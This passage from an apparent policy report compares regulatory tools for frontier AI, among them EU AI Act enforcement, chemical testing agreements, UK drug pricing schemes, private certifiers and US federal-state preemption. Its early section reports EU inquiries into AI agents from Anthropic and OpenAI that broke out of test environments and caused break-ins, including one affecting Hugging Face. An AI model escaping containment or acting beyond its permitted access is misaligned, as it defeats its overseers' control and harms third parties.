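The regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the model threatens serious harm and the Commission finds an apparent breach of the Act. This is the closest European equivalent to the June export order against Anthropic. But the Commission has to rely on a published law, and before it fines a company it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

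Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual revenue above €500 million, 3% of that revenue. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. California can seek at most $1 million per violation of its own law.

These powers don't yet apply to every model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that models on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

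The AI Office is also short of staff. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain of at least 160 staff by 2030. He gauges the likely pace of enforcement from the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, within months of gaining its powers in 2023, but imposed its first fine, €120 million, only in December 2025. A frontier developer may replace a model several times in two years.

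### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that it sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal talks.

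In October, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests and said several Chinese companies had also received them, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both American companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

On November 6 the office sent both companies further questions about the break-ins by their agents. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still didn't know how many there had been or which had affected Europe. It had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies don't always know what their own agents are doing, so they may not be able to give a complete answer.

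Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Both companies have signed the whole code, so signing evidently doesn't protect a company from investigation after a serious accident.

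The main legal question, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), is whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over the break-ins.

According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official has taken the middle position that the rules don't apply during testing but start to apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. But the developer's mistake, a badly sealed test environment, came before the escape, while the exemption still held. Bloomberg's sources describe another theory, that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal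 research. That theory may work better if the escaped model was a version of one already on sale.

If the lawyers are right, OpenAI and Anthropic may have violated the code but not the law. Signers agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including its development, but the Commission can't fine anyone for breaking that promise alone. It could still fine a company for answering its questions falsely or incompletely, even if the exemption applies. Both sides may therefore prefer binding commitments on how developers seal off their tests. The Commission would avoid a court ruling that might narrow the Act, and would draw less anger from President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

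### Chemical testing agreements in the United States

The American government has used a similar arrangement since 1986 to get chemicals tested. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) require manufacturers to test a chemical, but only by adopting a formal rule. To do that, the agency had to show that existing data were inadequate and that the chemical might be dangerous or people were widely exposed to it.

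In the early 1980s the EPA avoided much of this work by accepting companies' voluntary testing programs. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. In 1984 a federal court in New York ruled that these programs could not replace the rules Congress had called for, and two years later the EPA created "enforceable consent agreements".

A company that signs one accepts a list of tests, laboratory standards for them, and deadlines for reporting the results. It must also notify the EPA when it exports the chemical. The agreement takes the form of an order under the testing section of the Act, so missing a deadline breaks the law just as violating a rule would. Penalties are now close to $50,000 a day for each violation. The American agreements are stronger than the European code in this respect because the EPA doesn't have to show that a late test also violated some broader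 duty.

Outsiders who ask in time can also join the negotiations, and the EPA generally won't sign if one of them files a reasoned objection. The families of the Boeing victims had nothing like this. But opponents can also use an objection to block a deal, and the agency then has to go back to writing a rule.

The testing record is modest. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were on the market when its reviews began in 1979. Agreements covered about 60 chemicals. Agency officials said that a rule could take from 2 to 10 years to finish, so a company that refused to sign an agreement could expect to go years without having to test. An agreement also binds only its signers, whereas a rule covers every manufacturer of the chemical.

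The negotiations over PFOA, a persistent chemical used in making Teflon, show how little the EPA could get. The agency began talks in 2003, and by 2005 it had agreements only on what happens when products made with such chemicals are burned. In 2006 it turned to an unenforceable pledge. Eight companies promised to cut emissions and product content of PFOA by 95% by 2010 and to work toward eliminating it by 2015, and the EPA reported that all of them met the goals. The pledge is one of the better arguments for unenforceable promises, but fear of liability also gave the companies a strong reason to act. DuPont had just paid more than $10 million for failing to report what it knew about the chemical, and private lawsuits were under way.

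In 2016 Congress let the EPA order tests without first issuing a rule, so a company that refuses to negotiate can now face an order much sooner. CAISI's testing agreements resemble the programs that the court rejected in 1984, except that no statute requires the AI tests.

### British medicine prices

Britain has run voluntary pricing schemes for branded medicines since 1957. The current scheme began in 2024 and runs to the end of 2028. The government and the industry's trade association agree how fast the National Health Service's spending on these medicines may grow. If sales grow faster, member companies pay back the excess as a percentage of their own sales.

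If the limit for a year is £10.2 billion and sales reach £11.2 billion, the companies together owe £1 billion, or about 9% of sales. The actual scheme works on the same principle but sets different rates for newer and older medicines. In return for paying, members avoid statutory price controls and get commitments on how quickly the NHS takes up new medicines.

Any company that doesn't join the voluntary scheme falls under a statutory scheme with its own payment percentage. Breaking the statutory scheme's rules can cost up to £100,000, or £10,000 for each day the breach lasts. If a member's conduct makes the voluntary scheme ineffective for that company, the health secretary can expel it by written notice, without first winning a lawsuit or passing a law. The statutory scheme then applies to the company.

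This arrangement has brought in a lot of money, and the government expected the 2024 scheme to save the NHS £14 billion over five years. Nearly seven decades of renewals suggest that both sides have usually preferred a deal. But the government has repeatedly had to adjust the fallback. Until 2018 the statutory scheme relied on a cut in list prices instead of a payment on sales, and some companies moved products or whole businesses into it because it cost them less. Parliament had to pass an act in 2017 to let the government collect similar payments from companies outside the voluntary scheme.

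The voluntary rate then rose from 5.1% in 2021 to 26.5% in 2023. AbbVie and Eli Lilly left the scheme in January 2023, but the government raised the statutory rate to 27.5% from April, so leaving saved them little. Officials try to keep the two schemes roughly equal in cost, which seems sensible. Companies would leave the voluntary scheme if the statutory one were much cheaper, and they would have little real choice about joining if it were much more expensive.

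Companies can make threats too. In September 2025 Merck abandoned a £1 billion research center in London, and drugmakers blamed the government for undervaluing their products. That December, in a trade deal with the United States, Britain agreed to hold the rate on newer medicines to 15% or less from 2026. Frontier developers could threaten to build their data centers elsewhere or delay a model's release in one country. Under a statutory fallback, a company that refuses to sign is still regulated, but it can bargain over how strict the regulation is.

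### Private certifiers and a shield from lawsuits

American law has no equivalent of the AI Act for a code to rest on. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using ordinary liability law as the fallback instead. Dean Ball, who also co-wrote *Kicking the Tires*, thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, so he would have private bodies do most of the work:

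1. A legislature creates a government commission that licenses private certifiers.
2. A developer can choose to have a certifier check it against the certifier's published safety standards, with an audit every year.
3. While it holds a certificate, nobody can sue the developer in tort for harm caused by a customer's misuse of its models. (Tort law lets people claim compensation for injuries.) The protection doesn't cover recklessness, gross negligence or deceit.
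4. The certifier can withdraw the certificate from a developer that breaks the standards.
5. The commission reviews the certifiers and can revoke the license of one that ignores its clients' breaches.

If a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital, the hospital could sue the criminal but normally not the developer. OpenAI would still have been liable for the Hugging Face break-in, because its own agents did the damage during its own test. Ball would also have certifiers examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because individual models change almost weekly. Certifiers could also pass safety information between rival developers, which might risk breaking antitrust law if they shared it directly.

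The value of the shield depends on how much developers fear these lawsuits. If a developer sees a 5% chance each year of a $2 billion judgment over misuse, it should accept certification that costs up to $100 million a year. If it expects courts to nearly always blame the criminal alone, and puts the chance at 0.5%, the limit falls to $10 million a year. Nobody knows yet which estimate is closer, because few such cases have reached a verdict. A court decision against a developer would probably persuade more developers to join the scheme than any improvement in the standards would.

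The main objection is that certifiers may compete to be lenient. Developers choose their certifier and pay its fees, so a strict certifier loses clients to a more lenient one. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could take their mortgage securities to whichever agency would rate them highest. If a lenient certificate also took away an injured person's right to sue, the public would be worse off than with no scheme.

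Ball acknowledges the risk of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it. Certifiers must be independent of the industry to get a license, and the license can be revoked. Developers that relied on a certifier that lost its license would lose their certificates and the protection that comes with them, unless another certifier accepted them. A developer with billions at stake therefore has some reason to avoid the most lenient certifier, since the commission is most likely to revoke its license.

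The reply is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the commission, which would have to notice that a certifier was lax before an accident made it obvious. That requires much of the expertise that Ball doubts a government regulator can keep up to date. Revoking a license would also be a drastic step if only two or three certifiers existed, because it would expose several major developers to lawsuits at once, and they would all lobby against it. The inspector general who could not realistically exclude Pfizer from Medicare faced a similar choice.

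An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better safeguard. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, a team of economists including Esther Duflo assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck part of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution.

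Random assignment would remove the competition for clients, but it would also remove developers' choice of certifier, which Ball considers essential. He wants several certifiers with different standards because nobody yet knows which approach to AI safety works best. A legislature could keep some of that choice by letting a developer choose a set of standards while the commission picks and pays the auditor who checks it. The FRONTIER Act, a later proposal, also relies on outside verification organizations, which raises the same question of who chooses them.

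## Securing compliance from states: acceptance acts, conditional money and model laws

Under Dean Ball's proposal, private certifiers would need a license from a government commission, which either Congress or a state legislature could create. Congress can regulate people and companies directly, but it cannot order state legislatures or officials to carry out its programs, so it could not require states to create a commission. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made states either regulate low-level radioactive waste as Congress instructed or take legal ownership of the waste. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it ruled that Congress could not make local sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers.

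The federal government often wants the states' help because they have inspectors, police and courts that it lacks. So it offers them money or power, or threatens to withdraw money or do the job itself.

### Acceptance acts

The oldest method is an offer that a state legislature accepts by passing a law. The Morrill Act of 1862 offered each state 30,000 acres of federal land for every senator and representative it had, which the state would sell to fund a college. The legislature had two years to accept. A state that accepted but did not provide a college within five years had to repay whatever it had earned from the land.

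The Pittman-Robertson Act of 1937 still distributes to states the proceeds of a federal tax on guns and ammunition, recently about $1 billion a year, mainly for wildlife conservation. A state gets nothing until its legislature has assented to the Act and banned the use of hunters' license fees for anything except running the state fish and game department. If a later legislature spends the fees on something else, which an accountant can detect, the state can lose its federal share until it puts the money back.

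States can refuse conditional federal money. In 1921 the Sheppard-Towner Act offered money for the health of mothers and infants, and 45 of the 48 states eventually joined. Massachusetts refused and sued, arguing that Congress was buying powers that belonged to the states. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1923, partly because Massachusetts could decline the money. Congress let the funding end in 1929, which removed the states' federal incentive to keep their programs.

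### Agreement States and clean air plans

Since 1959, the federal nuclear regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has been able to offer states authority instead of money. It can let a state take over the licensing of most radioactive materials, such as those in hospitals and industrial gauges, while nuclear power plants stay under federal control. A state that accepts this role is called an Agreement State.

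1. The governor certifies that the state has an adequate program and wants the responsibility.
2. The NRC checks that the program protects the public and is compatible with its own.
3. The two sides sign, and the NRC stops licensing those materials in that state.
4. NRC staff and regulators from other Agreement States review the program every few years.
5. If the program deteriorates, the NRC can put it on probation, or suspend or end the agreement and license the materials itself.

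Kentucky signed the first agreement in 1962. About 40 states now have one, and they oversee almost nine in ten of the country's licenses for these materials. States gain local control and collect the license fees. Their fees are often lower than the NRC's, so hospitals tend to support the agreements. Idaho returned its program to the NRC in 1991, and the NRC put Georgia's on probation in 2013 after a poor review. The NRC's threat to take over a state's program is believable because it already licenses the same materials in the remaining states.

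The Clean Air Act puts more pressure on states. The EPA sets national limits for pollutants such as ozone, and each state writes a plan to meet them. Once the EPA approves a plan, the plan's rules also bind companies under federal law. If a state doesn't submit an adequate plan, sanctions begin after 18 months. A company that wants to build a large new plant in the affected area then has to arrange two tons of pollution cuts elsewhere for each ton it will emit. Six months later, the area loses most of its federal highway money. The EPA also has two years to write a plan itself.

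Sanctions seldom get as far as the highway money, because states usually submit something first. Texas shows how the federal takeover works. In 2010 it refused to issue permits for greenhouse gases, so the EPA issued them, and companies building large plants there needed permits from both. The state had little to fear from the EPA directly, but its own industry complained about delays and wanted a single regulator. The legislature relented in 2013, and Texas took over the permits the following year.

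### How far Congress can push with money

In 1984 Congress told states to raise the drinking age to 21 or lose part of their federal highway money, 5% in the first year and 10% after that. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued and lost. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court set out the limits on conditions like this one:

1. The spending must serve the general welfare.
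2. The condition must be clear enough for a state to know what it is accepting.
3. It must relate to the federal purpose of the money.
4. It must not make the state violate some other part of the Constitution.
5. The pressure must not amount to compulsion.

The Court called the threatened 5%, which was less than half a percent of South Dakota's budget, "relatively mild encouragement". By 1988 every state had a drinking age of 21, though for years Louisiana's law punished young people for buying alcohol but let bars sell it to them.

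The Court first found that Congress had broken the fifth limit in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act expanded Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, and a state that refused the expansion could lose all its existing Medicaid money. That was more than 10% of the average state's budget, and Chief Justice Roberts called it "a gun to the head". After the ruling, states could refuse the expansion and keep their old funding, and several still do. Nobody knows where between half a percent and 10% of a state's budget the pressure becomes too great.

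Congress wrote the conditions in both cases. A president who adds his own has a further problem, because Congress controls spending. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that President Trump could not withhold grants from cities that limited their help to immigration officers, since Congress had not authorized him to.

### Model laws: cigarettes and insurance

In November 1998, 46 states settled their lawsuits against the four largest cigarette makers, which agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years (the other four states had already settled separately). The companies would have to raise prices to pay for the settlement, and smaller rivals that hadn't signed could then undercut them. The settlement therefore included a model law requiring any manufacturer that stays out to pay into an escrow account, for each cigarette it sells in the state, roughly what it would have owed as a signer.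 The money stays there for up to 25 years in case the state wins a judgment against the manufacturer.

No state had to pass the model law, but a state that didn't risked losing payments. If the companies that signed the settlement lose more than two percentage points of market share from their 1997 level, and an economics firm finds that the settlement contributed significantly to the loss, their payments to the states fall by 3% for each point beyond two. Suppose they owe $8 billion in a year and have lost seven points. Their payments would fall by 15%, or $1.2 billion. States that have passed the model law and "diligently enforced" it are exempt, and the other states also absorb the exempt states' shares of the reduction. If the states that failed to enforce the law were together entitled to a tenth of the money, they could lose their entire $800 million.

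All 46 states passed the model law, but enforcement varied. In 2013 arbitrators ruled that six states, including Pennsylvania and Missouri, had not diligently enforced it in 2003. Those states together lost hundreds of millions of dollars, though courts later restored some of the money. The ruling came ten years after the lapses, a long delay for a penalty meant to influence legislators who face election every two or four years.

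The companies had a strong incentive to monitor the states, because every lapse they could prove saved them money. The arrangement also dealt with the free-rider problem of voluntary agreements, since rivals that refused to sign still had to pay. Small manufacturers argued, with some justification, that the big companies were using state law to raise their rivals' costs. The states suing OpenAI could consider a similar deal, in which OpenAI accepts outside testing and pays less to any state that doesn't require the same testing of its competitors. They would need to watch for terms that protect OpenAI's market share more than they protect the public.

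Insurance regulators spread model laws with much less money. Congress has left insurance mostly to the states since 1945. After several large insurers failed in the 1980s and some members of Congress considered a federal takeover, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners began accrediting state insurance departments in 1990. To qualify, a state needs laws substantially similar to the model laws on the association's list, and enough trained staff to apply them. Reviewers reassess each department every five years.

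The National Association of Insurance Commissioners can't fine states, but it can withdraw accreditation from those that don't pass its model laws. Other states generally accept an accredited state's examination of an insurer's finances, while an insurer based in an unaccredited state may have to go through several examinations. Local insurers therefore have a reason to lobby for the model laws. New York lost its accreditation in 1993 over missing laws, apparently without much harm to its insurers, perhaps because the state was too large a market to shun. Every state is accredited today.

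A federal deadline can speed this up. In 2017 the United States agreed with the EU that states would stop requiring qualified European reinsurers, which insure other insurers, to post collateral in America. The Treasury could override state laws that still conflicted after September 2022. The association rewrote its model law in 2019 and made adopting the new version a condition of accreditation, and the states did so.

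### From a failed moratorium to an executive order

On AI, the federal government has mostly been trying to stop states from legislating. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. By then its sponsors had turned it into a funding condition that would have required states taking a share of new broadband money to pause their AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, played an important part in defeating it, according to Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Moriarty (2026) reports in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that an attempt to put the moratorium into a defense bill also failed.

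President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, assigned work to four parts of the government but did not itself cancel any state law.

| What the order called for | Deadline | Progress during 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | January | Formed January 9; the department backed xAI against Colorado and Minnesota |
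| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11 | Still stalled in late May |
| Commerce Department notice barring listed states from leftover broadband money | March 11 | Not issued by September 30 |
| FTC statement on when federal law overrides state AI laws | March 11 | Proposed July 1; still a proposal in late November |
| Federal Communications Commission proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Stalled in late May |

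The order also told agencies to consider adding a condition to their discretionary grants. A state whose AI law conflicts with the president's policy would have to sign "a binding agreement" not to enforce that law while the grant lasts.

### The broadband money

The leftover broadband money comes from BEAD, a $42.45 billion program that Congress created in 2021 to connect homes without fast internet. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, changed the program's rules in 2025 to cut costs, and about $21 billion remains after states chose their building projects. Keith (2026) reports in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that New Hampshire received $18.6 million for construction and has nearly $200 million left for other uses. Nebraska has received about $57 million of its original $405 million, according to Bamer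 (2026) in *Federal Government Issues New Broadband Agreement for Satellite Internet Providers*.

The threat to this money has affected legislatures, although the government has not named a single "onerous" law. Missouri expects to have $900 million left over. Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reports that colleagues of Joe Nicola, a Republican state senator, warned that his bill to keep people and companies liable for harm caused by AI could cost the state all of it. In Louisiana, representatives pulled or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office told them that the White House opposed the bills. This is less clear evidence that the money mattered, since Republicans there may have been reluctant to cross a Republican president.

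NTIA's chief of staff had said that the agency would target only a "handful" of state laws that directly affect AI's development. Nicola's bill may never have been at risk, but nobody could check because no list existed. If Missouri's legislators thought there was a 20% chance that the bill would put the state on the list, and a 50% chance that the money would otherwise arrive, passing it would cost an expected $90 million, which is a lot for one liability bill. As with the vague threats in Lyon and Maxwell's model, uncertainty about the trigger can make people more cautious than a precise rule would.

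The threat of withholding money weakens when a state doubts that the money will ever come, because the state has less to lose. NTIA announced in September that states could spend some of the money on another round of construction, but it postponed decisions on other uses and on the AI condition. Broadband Breakfast's *FBA, Benton Pleased By New BEAD Round, Electric Co-ops Want 'Course Correction'* (2026) reports that further guidance would wait until the agency had a better idea of that round's cost, which would take months. Six senators from both parties wrote to demand the guidance.

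In court, the condition would probably pass the test in *NFIB*, because $900 million is a one-time payment and less than 2% of what Missouri spends in a year. It is weaker on the other limits. States joined the program years before anyone mentioned AI, so they had no clear notice of the condition, and the link between AI laws and laying cable is thin. The order tells Commerce to explain that link in its notice. The condition's biggest weakness is lack of authority, because Congress never wrote it. In Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026), House Democrats call the plan "blatantly unlawful" and an impoundment, meaning a refusal to spend money that Congress has appropriated. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, told MS NOW (*Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI*) that he would sue if the administration withdrew the state's funds, though he has no grounds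 to sue until then.

BEAD already requires states to promise not to enforce two other kinds of law against companies that win BEAD money: net neutrality laws, which stop internet providers from favoring some traffic, and limits on broadband prices. The promise covers a company's customers throughout the state, including those on lines the program didn't fund. According to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners* (2026), NTIA told providers in May to report any state that left this language out of its contracts. New York, which caps prices for low-income households, answered that every provider must follow state law, including the cap.

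In November California accepted $1.4 billion in BEAD funding, although advocacy groups had urged it to refuse, and wrote to the Commerce Department that the grant terms were vague and did not override state law. According to Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, the state still wanted to enforce its net neutrality law and its carrier-of-last-resort rules, which oblige some phone companies to serve anyone who asks. The administration gave the letter little weight, according to Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*. *Dole* supports California's position if the terms really are vague, but the state knew how the agency read them when it accepted, which makes it harder to claim surprise. The dispute will matter once California enforces one of these rules against a company that won BEAD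 money, and a state that signed a similar promise about AI would face the same dispute.

### Colorado and Minnesota in court

The Justice Department's task force was meant to work from Commerce's list, and by March it had filed no lawsuits. In April the department joined one that xAI had brought against Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act, which had not yet taken effect, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) describes their arguments. xAI said the law would violate its freedom of speech by forcing it to redesign its Grok model to express Colorado's view of fairness. The Justice Department said the law violated equal protection because it guarded against unintended discrimination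 but exempted systems meant to increase diversity.

No judge ruled on either argument. On April 27 the court paused enforcement at the request of both sides. Colorado's legislature then introduced and passed a replacement within eight days, by votes of 57 to 6 and 34 to 1, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments. Companies will have to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them. The rules apply from January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

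This is the federal campaign's clearest success, though the lawsuit was only part of the cause. Colorado had already delayed the law twice, and a working group set up by Polis had spent months drafting a replacement. The suit probably influenced the timing and weakened those who wanted to keep more of the original law. The case produced no ruling, so another state can still pass the 2024 text, but it won't know whether the law would survive in court.

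Minnesota banned AI tools that "nudify" people, or generate realistic nude images of them from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department filed in its support (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). On September 4 the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, 2026). xAI appealed. The department's support is awkward because the December order promised that the White House would not ask Congress to override child safety laws, and the ban protects children as well as adults.

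### The FTC's preemption theory

On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI companies that secretly steer their models' answers. According to the FTC (2026), a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The FTC argues that customers expect a model to aim for accurate answers, so they are misled when a state law pushes the developer to alter those answers. Because federal law forbids misleading customers, the FTC reasons, a state can't require it.

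The argument fails if the developer can tell its customers what it has changed, because it can then obey both laws. Moriarty finds that the FTC hardly argues for preemption and mostly restates its power over misleading claims. Mondaq (2026) suggests a stronger version, in which a state law could be preempted for obstructing the federal law's purpose, even if a company can comply with both. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. A final statement would not bind judges. The theory also has little to do with the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, which don't tell developers how to change a model's answers.

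### The House draft and the fight over a floor

Only Congress can reliably override state law, and in March 2026 the White House asked it to. Under the administration's proposal, states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" but could keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The proposal worried some Republican states too. A law professor told the Associated Press that such a statute "could knock out parts" of Texas's AI law, which passed with bipartisan support.

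Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill on June 4. It would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States would keep their rules on how people use AI, along with general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws. In exchange, the largest developers would take on federal safety duties. Both the duties and the ban on state laws would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)).

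The House draft's federal duties put it on firmer legal ground than the 2025 moratorium. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not forbid states to legalize sports betting. Congress can override state law by regulating private parties, but it can't tell legislatures what not to pass. The moratorium contained no federal rule for developers. Its defenders could have argued that it gave developers a right to be free of state rules, like the airline law the Court accepted in the same opinion, but the House draft wouldn't need that argument.

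*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office named the state laws at risk, including a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on watermarking AI content. Federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The draft was later split into separate bills. Eleven had cleared the House Science Committee by September, but none had reached the floor. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

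Then Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and on November 19 Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead. If federal law required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, it would override California's 15-day deadline under either version. A state could still require reports within 24 hours under a floor, but not under the July text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes.

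A floor is hard to apply because someone has to decide which law is stricter. One law might require two audits a year of a few controls, while another requires a single audit of the whole company. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. Unless Congress names an agency, judges would decide case by case.

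### States copying one another

States kept legislating throughout. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group that wants a single national standard, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025 and 131 enacted (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Those figures overstate the burden on frontier developers, since most of that year's bills concerned protections such as limits on deepfakes and requirements to tell customers they are talking to a chatbot (CBS News, *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*). In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

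On frontier safety, New York and Illinois have mostly copied California. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill earlier in 2026 that would have made developers publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He plans to bring it back. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes his objection to the federal freeze: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." On the same panel, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, warned that differing state rules burden small businesses most. His point is fair for AI laws in general but weak for these frontier safety laws, because their main duties do not apply to small developers.

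California's law has become a model law without an official sponsor. No state receives money for adopting it, and no accreditor objects when a legislature changes a deadline or adds a duty. The states' versions are still similar, but they could diverge in any legislative session. The insurance regulators' method of accepting one another's examinations would help. If California and New York agreed to accept an audit done under Illinois's rules, a developer could satisfy three regulators with one inspection and would have a reason to lobby for the same text in a fourth state.

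## What can undo a signed agreement: the Clean Truck Partnership and the limits in US law

A state that expects to lose its power to regulate an industry can try to secure by contract the conduct it would otherwise require by law. California did this with truck makers in 2023. That agreement is the nearest precedent for a state that wants AI developers to keep following its safety law even if Congress overrides it. The truck makers signed and praised the deal, but two years later asked a federal judge to void it.

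### The bargain of July 2023

The Clean Air Act bars states from setting emission standards for new vehicles, but it requires the EPA to waive that ban for California unless one of three narrow objections applies. Mondaq's *Clearing The Air* counts more than 50 waivers since the 1960s. Other states can then adopt California's standards.

Between 2021 and 2023 the California Air Resources Board (CARB) adopted three sets of rules for heavy trucks. The first made manufacturers sell a rising share of zero-emission trucks. The second cut the limit on nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, by three-quarters for 2024 models and by nine-tenths from 2027. The third required every new truck from model year 2036 to be zero-emission. The manufacturers' trade association sued in 2022, claiming that CARB had not given the industry the four years' notice the law requires, but later withdrew the suit. CARB opened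 talks that autumn because it worried that more lawsuits would delay its clean-air plans.

The two sides announced the Clean Truck Partnership nine months later. CARB agreed to match the EPA's nitrogen oxide limits from 2027, loosen its own limits before then, and give at least four years' notice of new requirements. Ten manufacturers, including Daimler, Volvo, Ford and Cummins, promised to meet California's rules "irrespective of the outcome of any litigation" over the waivers or CARB's authority. They also promised not to challenge the rules or file briefs supporting anyone who did.

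The makers got time to redesign their engines, and CARB got protection in case it lost in court. But the agreement contained no general penalty for breach. It also included the 2036 rule, for which the EPA had never granted a waiver. CARB applied for one but withdrew the application in January 2025, a week before President Trump took office.

CARB carried out much of its side early. Its *Clean Truck Partnership Commitments* (2024) lists several promises as completed by that December, including guidance on how manufacturers could show they had stayed within a cap on older engines.

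### How it came apart

Nebraska sued the manufacturers in November 2024 for agreeing to follow electric-truck rules even if those rules were unlawful. A month later, a business group filed suit in Illinois against all the signers.

In February 2025 the EPA sent California's waivers to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel recent agency rules by a simple majority. The Government Accountability Office had concluded that a waiver is an order on a single application and therefore not a "rule" under the Act. Congress passed resolutions cancelling the waivers anyway, and Trump signed them on June 12. California and ten other states sued the same day.

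The manufacturers now had contradictory instructions. Governor Gavin Newsom told CARB to keep working with them on their commitments and to favor compliant companies in state purchasing. On August 7 the Justice Department wrote to three of them demanding that they stop complying, but its letters named no penalty. Selling trucks in California without CARB's certificate could cost a manufacturer up to $48,788 per truck.

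Daimler thought it had not broken its word. In a letter quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking, it pointed out that the waivers had not been lost through "any litigation or private party challenge". That is a fair reading of the clause, which mentioned only litigation, but a less convincing reading of the bargain, since CARB plainly wanted a promise that would survive the loss of its waivers. A clause that named Acts of Congress would have closed this gap, but it would also have looked even more like a plan to evade federal law.

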